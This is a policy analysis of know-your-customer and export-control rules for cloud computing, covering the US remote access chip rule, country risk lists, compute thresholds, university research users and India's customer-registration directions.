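In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk, a senior fellow at an American think tank, explained the choice of countries. He said the four in Southeast Asia had become hubs for chips bound for China or for Chinese laboratories renting computing power. He cited a White House statement that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand. He called Brazil the outlier and suggested its looser rules on disclosing who runs a company might explain its inclusion, but said he didn't follow that market closely.

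The United Arab Emirates has a separate license requirement, as Holland & Knight reported, but it isn't really new. It comes from a July 2026 rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), which moved the country into a favored group for many other goods but kept the requirement for advanced chips. The rule exempts government agencies, two approved local AI companies, and certain American AI companies and their subsidiaries. BIS presumes approval for everyone else.

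A state link exempts the buyer from the license here, although it usually invites more questions. The exemption doesn't cover government-owned corporations, so the Abu Dhabi fund building a data center would need BIS to approve it by name. In explaining the favorable treatment, BIS mentioned the country's export-control system, the American export-control officer posted there, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. The investment has little to do with whether a chip sold in Dubai will stay there.

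### High-risk lists and special measures

Money-laundering law has used country lists for longer. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international standards, keeps a short black list that includes North Korea and Iran, and a grey list of countries that have promised to fix weaknesses in their laws or enforcement. The grey list usually has around 20 countries. FATF wants banks to take a grey listing into account, but doesn't ask them to apply stricter checks to everyone from the country. The European Union keeps its own list, and European banks must apply stricter checks to business involving any country on it.

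Politics affects these lists as well. In February 2019, the European Commission proposed one that included Saudi Arabia and four American territories. The member states unanimously rejected it a month later.

US law also lets the Treasury declare a whole country a money-laundering concern and cut its banks off from accounts at American banks. The "special measures" in the 2024 proposed rule closely resemble this power. The Commerce Secretary could act against a country if a significant number of foreign persons there used American IaaS for cyberattacks, or offered it to others who did.

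The Bureau of Industry and Security listed what the Secretary would have to consider first:

- evidence that attackers had obtained American IaaS in the country, including through resellers
- how much malicious activity came from the country
- whether it had a legal-assistance treaty with the United States, and how helpful its authorities had been in practice

He would also consult other departments and consider the harm to legitimate business. The measure would take effect 30 days after publication and could forbid accounts or set conditions on them.

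These special measures would apply to foreign persons located in the country and to accounts opened on their behalf. A local citizen might lose her server, but an American living there could keep his, as could a local citizen who had moved to Paris. The 30 days would give honest customers time to move their data, but attackers would have that time too. Some respondents to the 2021 consultation feared that the threat alone would drive foreign customers to providers outside the United States.

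| Scheme | Which country counts | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Section 744.24 | Headquarters of the customer or its ultimate parent | License needed above the threshold |
| Five-country requirement | Where the chips go, unless the recipient has an American headquarters or ultimate parent | License needed, decided case by case |
| UAE requirement | Where the chips go, unless every recipient is approved | License needed, with approval presumed |
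| AI Diffusion Rule (rescinded) | Where the chips go and the buyer's headquarters | Few limits, a quota or near-certain refusal |
| Special measures (proposed) | Where a foreign customer is located | Conditions on accounts, or a ban |
| EU high-risk list | Country involved in the customer relationship or payment | Stricter checks by banks |

### Whether country predicts risk

Section 744.24 is meant to limit what companies from restricted countries can rent, so a parent company headquartered in Shanghai is itself what the provider is looking for. The other schemes use the customer's country to estimate some other risk, such as chips being diverted or the customer being a hacker.

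Some evidence supports the guess about Southeast Asia. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese firms dominate the rental market in the region's data centers. But ByteDance rented chips in Norway, and Tencent rented them in Japan and Australia. None of those countries is among the five, so only the headquarters test would catch these rentals.

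The billing country is a worse guide. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales, but only 1 percent of the chips are used there, according to 2025 figures in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said most advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. An invoice address there is therefore a reason to ask where the chips are going.

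In *Mapping the global geography of cybercrime with the World Cybercrime Index* (2024), Bruce and colleagues asked 92 cybercrime experts which countries were the most important sources of cybercrime. A few countries dominated the answers, so a customer's country tells a provider something about the risk. But the United States came fourth, behind Russia, Ukraine and China, and Britain came eighth. The rankings also reflect opinions about where criminals live, which may differ from where they appear to be when they rent a server.

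Even an accurate ranking of countries by risk can be a bad reason to refuse customers. Suppose a provider has 20,000 customers in a listed country and 480,000 elsewhere, and that 1 in 200 of the first group are hackers, compared with 1 in 4,000 of the second. A customer in the listed country is then 20 times as likely to be a hacker. But refusing the whole country would turn away 19,900 honest customers to stop 100 hackers, and the 120 hackers elsewhere would remain. If half of the 100 then opened accounts through a neighboring country, the refusal would stop only 50.

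### What happens after a country is listed

People do move their business in this way. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) studied a campaign against tax havens. When havens signed treaties to share information about depositors, some tax evaders moved their money to havens with fewer treaties, and little money returned to the evaders' home countries.

Chip controls have followed a similar course. After the first controls of October 2022, BIS saw Chinese organizations using third countries to divert or access restricted chips. A year later, it extended the license requirements to more countries, including Vietnam and Saudi Arabia, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) put the new total at 43 countries.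 The five-country requirement continues this pattern, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries.

Listing can also be costly for the country. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP after a grey listing. In 2016, Collin, Cook and Soramäki found a smaller effect in payment records: listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad but sent as many as before. The effect of a listing is hard to separate from that of the problems that led to it.

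Banks sometimes leave a country altogether, which regulators call de-risking. In Belize, only two of nine banks still had full services from foreign partner banks in 2016, according to the IMF. The foreign banks had not found crimes at the other seven. Investigating each bank in such a small market may have cost more than the business was worth.

The best argument for lists is that they put pressure on governments. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that listed countries were quicker to pass the laws FATF wanted. The first responses to the five-country requirement fit that pattern. According to *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026), Singapore offered to help American officials check how companies there use their chips, and said it did not "condone companies using their association with Singapore"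 to evade foreign laws. But Singapore had begun investigating Megaspeed in February 2025, long before the listing.

Malaysia says it is tightening its controls, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that in the worst case the new requirements could cut the country's 2027 growth by 0.19 percentage points. That loss would be modest for the country but large for a data center operator waiting for a license.

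### A dissident and a state laboratory

A dissident who rents a server for an opposition newspaper may live in the same city as a state laboratory that designs missiles. Checks based only on country treat them alike, which is unfair to the dissident, and cutting off her service may even help the government the checks are aimed at. The US Treasury recognized this problem in September 2022, when it widened a sanctions exemption during protests in Iran so that technology companies could offer Iranians more communication tools and supporting cloud services.

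Country rules can also affect people who are no longer in the country. In December 2018, the messaging company Slack closed accounts that it had linked to Iran, partly through IP addresses. Some belonged to people who lived in Canada or elsewhere and had only visited Iran. Slack apologized and restored accounts that it had closed by mistake. Rules based on nationality are even harder to defend, because moving abroad doesn't change a person's nationality. In Britain, equality law treats nationality as part of race, so a provider that refused people because of their passports would need a legal requirement to justify it.

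The usual reply is that a customer's country should raise the level of checking without deciding the outcome. This is much fairer than a ban, but banks' experience suggests that extra checks can lead to refusals. A provider would probably rather lose a customer who pays $20 a month than spend $500 reviewing her. The extra checks for small accounts from listed countries should therefore cost only a few dollars.

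The extra check also has to fit the reason for concern. A state laboratory can easily prove who it is, so a signed end-user statement would be more useful than another identity document. The dissident may fear that her government will steal the provider's copy of her passport, and the provider would protect her by keeping a note instead of a copy.

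## Covering every customer above a compute threshold

A provider can also verify all customers who rent a lot of computing power, wherever they come from. A Canadian laboratory, a Texas start-up and a Shanghai retailer that each wanted 10,000 GPUs would go through the same check, so none would gain anything by posing as American. The provider's billing records already contain most of the information it needs to apply this rule.

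### Egan and Heim's proposal

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require American providers to verify the identity of any customer who uses as much computation as went into the leading AI models of the day. They suggested starting at the level of GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were then among the most capable models. They cited an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, so any customer the rule covered could afford the paperwork. They expected the rule to cover only a handful of models.

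The threshold would move after regular reviews by government and industry. It might fall as developers learned to get the same results from less computation, or rise as society got better at handling the risks.

A provider would collect more information about these customers than under the 2024 proposed rule. It would ask a company for its tax number, its directors' names and proof of incorporation, and ask key staff and beneficial owners for their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers. It would also ask roughly what the computing power was for, watch for use that didn't match the answer, and record whom it supplied and whom it refused.

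Providers would report only customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government, and nationality would matter again at this stage. The suggested warning signs include owners based in a country of concern, board members with significant ties to one, and directors affiliated with its research institutions. Other signs are unrelated to country, such as money from an unclear source or a request for far more computing power than the leading models need. A provider would therefore run the same check on the Canadian laboratory and the Shanghai retailer, but would probably report only the retailer. It might also report the laboratory if one of its directors held a visiting post in Beijing, which seems a weak reason to do so.

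Egan and Heim see covering domestic customers as an advantage. The government would learn who was building the most powerful models and could check whether American AI companies were keeping the voluntary safety promises they made in 2023. They also suggest extending the scheme to companies that train models on their own machines, which would otherwise not be covered because they don't rent computing power.

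They thought the president could provide any missing legal authority through a new executive order. That looks optimistic for domestic customers, given the limits of the emergency powers law.

### Counting toward the threshold

Egan and Heim's threshold applies to a customer's total compute use over time, so a provider may not know at sign-up which customers will reach it. They suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer who reached it without completing the identity check would lose access.

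Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation behind AI models, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations (21 followed by 24 zeros) to train. A customer running 2,000 H100s at 40 percent of their top speed would reach that total in about ten months. The warnings would come after about five and eight months, leaving about two months after the second warning to finish the check.

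Egan and Heim expected few surprises, because customers usually arrange orders of this size with sales staff. They also expected most customers to be either far below the threshold or clearly above it. That was reasonable in 2023. But by June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ operations, so a threshold left at GPT-4's level would no longer cover only a handful of models.

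A running total can also catch the wrong customers. A hospital group that rented 1,000 H100s to read scans would reach GPT-4's total in about 20 months at the same rate of use, without training anything. Egan and Heim exclude running finished models from their proposal, but chip-hours look the same on a bill whether the customer is training a model or running one. They also note that developing a model can take two to four times as much computation as the final training run, so a developer could cross the threshold while building a model whose final run is well below it.

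Providers might avoid some of these errors by counting each project separately, or by looking at how the customer wants the chips connected. *Governing Through the Cloud* separates identity verification from "workload classification" (telling what kind of job is running) and "compute accounting" (measuring how much computation it uses). If a provider gets the classification or accounting wrong, it can check a customer's identity too late or check the wrong customer, even when the check itself is accurate.

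### The remote access threshold in chips

The remote access rule limits speed instead of a running total. A customer crosses the line as soon as it has access to enough chips, however briefly it uses them. The National Law Review arrived at its figure of 758 H100s by counting 15,832 TPP for each chip, and it makes the same conversion for newer hardware:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP each | Number that exceeds the limit |
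|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

A few racks of new chips can exceed a compute threshold that once took a room full of servers to reach. As that much computing power gets cheaper, more ordinary companies will be able to rent it.

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the values it works on. AI developers often train with 16-bit values, so dividing the H100's TPP of 15,832 by 16 gives its top speed for that work, about 990 trillion operations a second. At that speed, 758 chips could perform 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. But chips spend much of a training run waiting for data or for each other, and if they averaged 40 percent of top speed, they would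 perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴.

That is about a ninth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, and Epoch AI estimates around 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. DeepSeek's published figures for its V3 model imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled certain models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025).

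| Model or legal threshold | Operations | Approximate time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 to 5 months |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2 years |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4 years |
| AI Diffusion Rule's line for models | 10²⁶ | Over 10 years |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Over 50 years |

A company just below the limit could not train a model on the scale of Grok 4 quickly enough to be useful, but it could train one like DeepSeek V3 within half a year. It could also adapt or run much larger models that others had trained. The limit makes more sense as a restriction on this wider range of work, which fits the Bureau of Industry and Security's stated concern with running models as well as training them.

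### A limit for each customer or for a whole class

How much computing power a data center can rent to restricted customers without a license depends on whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of them as a class. A data center in Japan might have ten unrelated customers from restricted countries, each renting 80 H100s. Each customer rents about a tenth of the limit, so the data center needs no license if the limit is per customer. If the limit applies to the class, the customers' 800 chips count together as 12,665,600 TPP, and the data center needs a license.

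The AI Diffusion Rule set limits for both countries and individual buyers. Its default national quota, 790 million TPP according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), covered all of a country's buyers together. Its exception for small orders capped each buyer at 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) concludes that the remote access rule "does not clearly resolve" whether separate restricted customers count together. The rule defines aggregate TPP as a sum over chips, and that definition doesn't mention customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security writes of computing power for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in others. WilmerHale and Katten describe the rule differently on this point, and Morrison Foerster identifies the method of aggregation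 as a key issue for companies to raise in their comments.

Until BIS answers, a data center would be wise to count its restricted customers together. Doing so unnecessarily would mean some extra paperwork and perhaps turning away a customer, but counting them separately would break the rule if BIS disagrees.

If a limit applies to all restricted customers combined, one such customer with a single eight-chip server uses little of it, but 95 of them together exceed it. The provider can't know how many restricted customers it has until it identifies its customers.

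A data center doesn't always have to identify every customer. If one with 5,000 H100s has established that the customers renting 4,300 of them are not restricted, the remaining 700 chips cannot exceed the limit even if restricted customers are using all of them. A data center with 100,000 H100s would have to clear the customers renting more than 99 percent of its chips to have the same assurance, so it would have to examine many small accounts. Chip sellers may still expect more than this, because the rule's note on diligence refers to "any data center customers".

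### Customers who split their rentals

Even with a limit per customer, the provider can't ignore everyone below it, because related companies may rent separately. Sometimes they do so only because two departments have separate budgets.

Customers could deliberately stay below a compute threshold by splitting their work across several accounts. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and some customers responded in a similar way by breaking large sums into smaller ones. This is known as "structuring" and is now a crime. A cloud rule could also forbid splitting work to avoid the threshold. That would deter companies with careful lawyers, but an investigator would still have to connect the accounts. This would be harder than connecting bank accounts, because a cloud provider that checks nobody below the threshold may have only an email address and a payment card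 for each account, while a bank has verified names.

A compute threshold therefore requires some identification of customers below it. If the provider verified customers from 76 H100s upward, a tenth of the remote access limit, a party that wanted 758 without any check would need at least 11 accounts. Each extra account would give the provider another chance to notice a shared payment source or administrator. Egan and Heim suggest something similar, with light checks on all IaaS customers and full due diligence only for those using the most compute.

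Rentals from different providers are harder to add up, because no provider can see the others' accounts. Egan and Heim want providers to share information, but antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. They point out that US regulators have accepted the sharing of information about cyber threats. They also suggest private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. This would work well on verified tax numbers, but it would match two sister companies only if the providers also collected and compared information about each customer's parent company or owners.

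The remote access rule has a related gap. It adds up access across "linked" data centers, which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. Two unconnected data centers with different owners do not seem to fit that description, so neither owner would have to count what a restricted company rents from the other.

Splitting is less attractive for large training runs, because they need constant, fast communication between chips, so developers prefer one connected cluster. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model on machines spread across three continents, but judging by the model's published size, the run took about 6 × 10²² operations, a fortieth of what the 758 H100s could do in 90 days. Splitting is much easier for a customer who wants to run finished models, since separate copies can serve separate users.

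### Dangerous work below the threshold

A high threshold has the advantage of exempting almost all customers from identity checks, but a customer can do a lot of harm with very little computing power.

Egan and Heim accept that a compute threshold will miss some dangerous models. They cite work by Urbina and colleagues, who in 2022 altered a drug-discovery model to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. The model produced 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons, in less than six hours on the researchers' own server. Egan and Heim think a threshold low enough to cover such models would burden industry and give the government too much useless information, so they would leave these risks to other safeguards. That is reasonable for chemical weapons, because someone with a list of molecules still has to obtain ingredients and make the chemicals, and other controls apply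 to those steps. It is less reassuring for cyberattacks, which may need only the rented server.

The computation needed for a given ability also keeps falling. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, after a little over two years, 758 H100s running for 90 days could do work that once took GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The estimate is uncertain, but DeepSeek V3 fits it fairly well, since it did better than the original GPT-4 on many tests with about a sixth of the computation.

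This makes Egan and Heim's moving threshold hard to set. If the government raises it to keep pace with the largest models, it will still cover few customers, but it will no longer cover those building models as capable as the ones that worried it in 2023. Lowering the threshold to keep covering them will bring in more customers every year. Many ordinary companies and some university research groups can already afford to rent 758 H100s for 90 days.

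## University and public research users

A university research group that rents several hundred GPUs often does so under a single contract between the university and a cloud company, which professors, students and visiting researchers all use. A carmaker whose engineers share an account employs them and sets their tasks, but a university employs only some of its researchers, and even professors usually choose their own work. They may also collaborate with people in several countries whom the university neither pays nor supervises.

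Much research computing has no paying customer, because governments fund large machines and give researchers time on them. The provider therefore has no payment card to compare with a name. The 2024 proposed rule would still cover this free computing time, because its definition includes complimentary services offered by any US person (Giegling, López-Casero and Crosby, 2024, *Overview of the new rules regulating Infrastructure as a Service*). Read literally, the definition makes a university a provider if it lets outside researchers run their own software on its cluster, and the university would then have to verify the identities of the foreign researchers. The Commerce Department probably had only commercial clouds in mind, but it would need to write that limit into a final rule.

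### How public programs vet researchers

In the United States, the National Science Foundation funds ACCESS, a program that allocates time on research supercomputers. In January 2024, the foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing power, data and other tools for AI. Companies provide some of the computing power. Microsoft, for example, pledged $20 million in Azure cloud credits.

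ACCESS and the NAIRR pilot mainly serve researchers and teachers at American institutions, though the pilot has also admitted some small companies with federal grants. Eligibility depends on where the lead researcher works, not on her citizenship. A graduate student can lead a small ACCESS project if her adviser supports it in writing.

ACCESS applicants usually sign in with a university account and describe their project. A short description is enough for the smallest awards, while the largest require a full proposal that other scientists review. The program doesn't normally ask for a passport. The lead researcher can then add colleagues, including some abroad, and the center that operates the machine may run its own checks. The Department of Energy's laboratories, which supplied some of the NAIRR pilot's first machines, are stricter and require separate approval for foreign nationals.

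The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys supercomputers for the European Union and its partner countries, also looks at where applicants work rather than their nationality. A Portuguese physicist who works in São Paulo, for example, generally can't apply for time. Identity checks vary between sites. CINECA, the Italian center that runs EuroHPC's Leonardo machine, has asked new users to upload an identity document.

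Britain's AI Research Resource began with two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. It mainly serves researchers at British institutions and smaller British companies. Isambard-AI's users normally sign in through their home institution.

All these programs ask applicants what the computing is for, and for large awards an expert reads the answer. Few commercial providers learn as much about a customer's purpose. But a good proposal doesn't show that the researcher later ran the work she described.

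Most awards are also small. An award of 10,000 GPU-hours, spread over three months, keeps fewer than five GPUs running. But Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, each about as powerful as an H100, so a project that used 14 percent of the machine at once would exceed the threshold in the remote access rule. Because the machine is outside the United States and uses American chips, the rule could apply to such a project if the work were for a restricted company.

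### How a university vouches for its users

Federated login lets researchers use many of these machines without creating another password. The user picks her university from a list, and the website sends her to the university's login page. After she signs in, the university sends back a signed message confirming that she has an account. The message usually includes an identifier, and often her name, email address and status, such as student or staff. It doesn't normally include her nationality or home address.

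InCommon runs this system for American universities and research organizations. A service called eduGAIN connects it with similar systems in dozens of other countries, so a researcher in Warsaw can sign in to a machine in Bristol.

A login by itself doesn't show how carefully the university checked who she was. REFEDS, an international group of these federations, wrote an assurance framework that lets universities report how thorough their checks were. The table gives the framework's levels in simplified form.

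| Level | What the university has done | Nearest ordinary customer check |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Accepted the person's own details and confirmed an email address | Identification |
| Medium | Checked evidence of identity, for example a document shown over video | Verification |
| High | Also taken steps to confirm that the document is genuine and not lost or stolen | Stricter verification |
| Local enterprise | Whatever it requires before letting someone use its own administrative systems | Depends on the university |

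The framework also lets a university promise to update a person's status within either one month or one day after they leave. Until that update, a former student with a working login may look like a current one.

Universities can join eduGAIN without meeting the medium or high level, and many don't report a level at all, so a cloud provider should not treat every university login as a verified identity. But even an unrated login is usually better than an email address and a payment card, because the university can probably find the person. American employers must examine identity documents when they hire someone, and a university that sponsors a student's visa has her passport details, but the login doesn't pass this information to the cloud provider.

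Federated login also does not protect against the theft of login details. In May 2020, several European supercomputers, including ARCHER in Edinburgh, went offline after break-ins. Investigators found that intruders had used stolen logins belonging to researchers in Canada, China and Poland, apparently to mine cryptocurrency.

### Deemed exports and fundamental research

American universities already deal with one export rule that depends on a person's nationality. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg define a "deemed export" as sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign person inside the United States. If a professor in Michigan gives a Chinese student controlled instructions for making an advanced chip, the law treats this as an export to China. The rule goes by the recipient's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, and it exempts green card holders.

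Access to computing power is not in itself a deemed export. A student who runs a program on an H100 doesn't learn how to make the chip. BIS advised in January 2009 that renting out computing capacity fell outside the export regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took a similar view of foreigners who used software on an American server, provided they couldn't download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

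The student's access to files on the machine is a separate matter. If the professor keeps controlled source code in a shared folder, letting the student open it may require a license. The university then has to restrict access to the folder but not to the GPUs.

The remote access rule narrows the 2009 position only for data centers abroad, so a campus cluster in Michigan is unaffected. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on the weights of certain AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Someone who takes a trained model home no longer has to consider that control, though others may still apply.

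Most university science falls outside the deemed export rule because of the exclusion for fundamental research. Fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. Technology and software that arise from such research, and that the researchers intend to publish, are not subject to the export regulations. A project can lose the exclusion if its sponsor has the right to block publication.

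The exclusion doesn't apply to equipment. A professor can publish a new training method for anyone in Shanghai to read, but her university would still need a license to ship advanced GPUs there. A promise to publish also doesn't seem to exempt a data center abroad from the remote access rule, which depends on who gets the computing power.

BIS has sometimes accommodated research while keeping its controls. Its September 2024 rule on quantum computers and other advanced technologies excluded some deemed exports to avoid disrupting ongoing research, and allowed others under a general license with annual reports, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A rule on cloud customers could similarly let universities continue their research as long as they keep records.

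### A student, a joint project and a personal card

Suppose the Chinese student in Michigan is writing a doctoral thesis on language models, using 16 GPUs that her university rents from an American cloud company. The university counts as a US person, and so does she while she is in the country, so the 2024 proposal would not require the provider to verify either. If she flies to Chengdu for the summer and keeps working, the university is still the account holder. If the university instead owned the GPUs and counted as a provider, it might have to verify her once she left. It could do this in minutes, because it has her passport details on file.

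A Chinese graduate student's nationality doesn't show that she works for anyone in China, and neither does a scholarship from the Chinese government. The university would have a better reason to ask questions if she ran large computing jobs unrelated to her thesis, and her adviser is more likely than a cloud company to notice that.

In a second, harder case, a university in Vienna works with a Chinese university that the United States has put on the Entity List for its military ties. They plan to train a model on 1,000 H100s in a commercial data center in Austria, which is an unusually large project for academics. The data center probably needs a license if the Chinese team directs part of the training or is due to receive the model, assuming the remote access rule covers universities as well as companies. The case for requiring a license is weak if the Chinese team only reads the published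 paper.

With 50 GPUs instead of 1,000, the project would fall far below the threshold, but the partner would have the same military ties. Being on the Entity List wouldn't by itself prevent the partner from using a rented server. The Vienna university would face another risk if the model could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* says that under the May 2025 policy statement, BIS could put a foreign company on the Entity List for training such a model for a Chinese company, and BIS lists universities as well as companies.

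Federated login could help here. China's academic federation belongs to eduGAIN, so a member of the Chinese team might sign in through her own university, and the provider could check the university's name against the Entity List. But if the professor in Vienna gives her a guest account, her login will come from the university in Vienna. Universities can mark guests as affiliates instead of staff, and a provider could ask where any affiliate on a large project normally works.

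In the third case, a professor in Ohio needs eight GPUs for ten days to finish a paper. His purchasing office would take three weeks, so he uses his own card. At $2 per chip per hour, the bill is $3,840. The provider sees an individual with a home address, and the university may not know the account exists.

Under the 2024 proposal, a researcher who is a US person and uses a personal cloud account would not need to be verified, but a colleague in Munich who did the same would. An exemption for university accounts wouldn't help her, because her account is personal. Signing in through her university would prove that she works there, but not that the university has approved the work or will answer questions about it.

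### Exempting universities or trusting them

The main American university associations seem to have taken little part in the debate over the 2024 proposed rule, and it is unclear whether any of them filed a comment. Feldgoise and Dohmen, who wrote from a university, did not discuss universities as customers.

The associations' comments on related rules suggest what they would want. In a letter on the Affiliates Rule, the Association of American Universities (AAU) and two other groups told BIS that their members spend heavily on export-control experts and faculty training. When BIS proposed wider controls on military end users in July 2024, AUECO, the association of university export-control officers, asked for more exclusions to cover routine academic activities in its *Comments on End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls* (2024). The University of California supported that request and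 welcomed the exclusions BIS had offered. In March 2025, EDUCAUSE (2025), an association for technology in higher education, and four other groups warned that a proposed rule on government information could impose needless security requirements on fundamental research.

These positions make it likely that universities would ask for an exemption from customer checks too. The 2024 proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) offers a possible route, because a provider could apply to exempt "a specific type of account or lessee". But the provider would need good practices against abuse, so having universities as customers wouldn't be enough to qualify. The Institute for Security and Technology (2024) discussed a consortium approach in its comments on this route and asked BIS to specify what a program must contain. Research computing centers might be able to apply together, which would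 suit small colleges that have no compliance staff.

A full exemption would cost little, but the government would have to decide which universities to exempt. Six of the eleven Chinese buyers in the tender documents that Reuters reviewed were universities or colleges, or parts of them, so an exemption for all universities would include them. An exemption for American universities alone would change little under the 2024 proposal, which already spares most American customers. It would matter more under a rule that covered every large customer.

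Exempting small amounts of computing is easier to defend. The AI Diffusion Rule exempted small chip purchases, and Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) named universities and research organizations as examples of exempt buyers. Like any size limit, though, a computing exemption would do little to help trace hackers.

Treating a university as an ordinary customer is simple if the provider checks only the institution. The University of Michigan's existence is easy to confirm, for example, and like a ministry it has no owner to identify. Checking everyone who logs in would cost more. At the department's estimate of $39 per check, a provider would spend $117,000 to check 3,000 research users, and a second provider would have to spend the same amount to check the same people.

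Letting the university vouch for its users avoids most of that cost. The provider would verify the university once and accept its logins, preferably at the medium level or above. In return, the university would record which person and project each login belongs to, and answer lawful requests within a few days. For large projects, the lead researcher would also name any outside partner who directs the work or will receive the model.

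| Research user | Universities exempt | University vouches | Ordinary customer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student in Michigan | Provider checks nobody | University confirms who she is | Provider checks the university, but perhaps not her |
| Joint project in Vienna | Provider may never hear of the partner | Lead researcher names the partner | Provider learns of the partner only if it asks |
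| Professor using his own card | Exemption doesn't cover him | Login can confirm his employer | Provider treats him as an individual |

Universities may hesitate to vouch for what thousands of people do on rented machines, and a provider shouldn't ask them to. Most can identify their users, but some manage accounts more carefully than others, and eduGAIN membership doesn't show whether a university has military ties. A provider would therefore still have to screen each university, and stop accepting logins from any that repeatedly failed to identify its users.

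## Individuals and small accounts

A person who rents one server in her own name has nobody to vouch for her, as a university can for the people who share its machines. Suppose a nurse in Manila wants to rent a small server for $6 a month to play a game with friends. Under the 2024 proposed rule, an American provider would have to verify her identity before opening the account, even for a free trial.

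There is almost no reason to check the identity of an individual with a small account to control AI computing. A free trial with $300 of credit would buy 150 hours on one H100 at $2 an hour. A customer would need about 11,000 such trials to match the computing that 758 H100s, the remote access threshold, can do in 90 days. Google doesn't let customers on its cloud trial use GPUs at all.

Small accounts matter a great deal for tracing cyberattacks because attackers can use the same kind of cheap server that individuals rent. FireEye, the security company that uncovered the SolarWinds intrusion in December 2020, reported that the attackers mostly used rented virtual servers in the same country as each victim. But the US government blamed that intrusion on Russia's foreign intelligence service, which could presumably get past an identity check.

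### Countries that identify every customer

In April 2022, India's computer emergency response agency, CERT-In, ordered data centers, cloud companies, virtual-server hosts and VPN companies to register all their customers. The order, *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022), makes no exception for small or domestic accounts.

| | India's directions | 2024 proposed rule |
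|---|---|---|
| Whose details the provider checks | Every customer's | Foreign customers' and foreign beneficial owners' |
| What it records besides contact details and IP addresses | Purpose and dates of the rental, and who owns the customer | Means of payment, places of use and beneficial owners |
| How long it keeps the records | At least five years after the customer leaves | At least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it |

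The Indian directions require "validated" names and addresses but don't specify how cloud companies should validate them. They list acceptable documents, such as passports and voter cards, only for cryptocurrency businesses. Providers asked for more time to set up the checks, and CERT-In's *Extension of timelines for enforcement of Cyber Security Directions* (2022) postponed validation from late June to 25 September 2022.

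Several VPN companies removed their servers from India rather than keep customer records for five years. ExpressVPN announced its withdrawal on 2 June (The Record, *ExpressVPN pulls servers out of India over cybersecurity law*, 2022). Surfshark and NordVPN followed (Inc42, *VPN Guidelines*, 2022), and Proton VPN left in September (Techdirt, *VPN Providers Remove Servers From India In Wake Of New Data Collection*, 2022). All four sell privacy, so keeping the records would have undermined their product. Amazon, Google and Microsoft kept their Indian data centers.

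ExpressVPN kept offering Indian IP addresses through servers in Singapore and Britain, and Proton made a similar arrangement. An Indian investigator may therefore still trace an attack to an Indian address and find no customer record, and the server is now outside the country.

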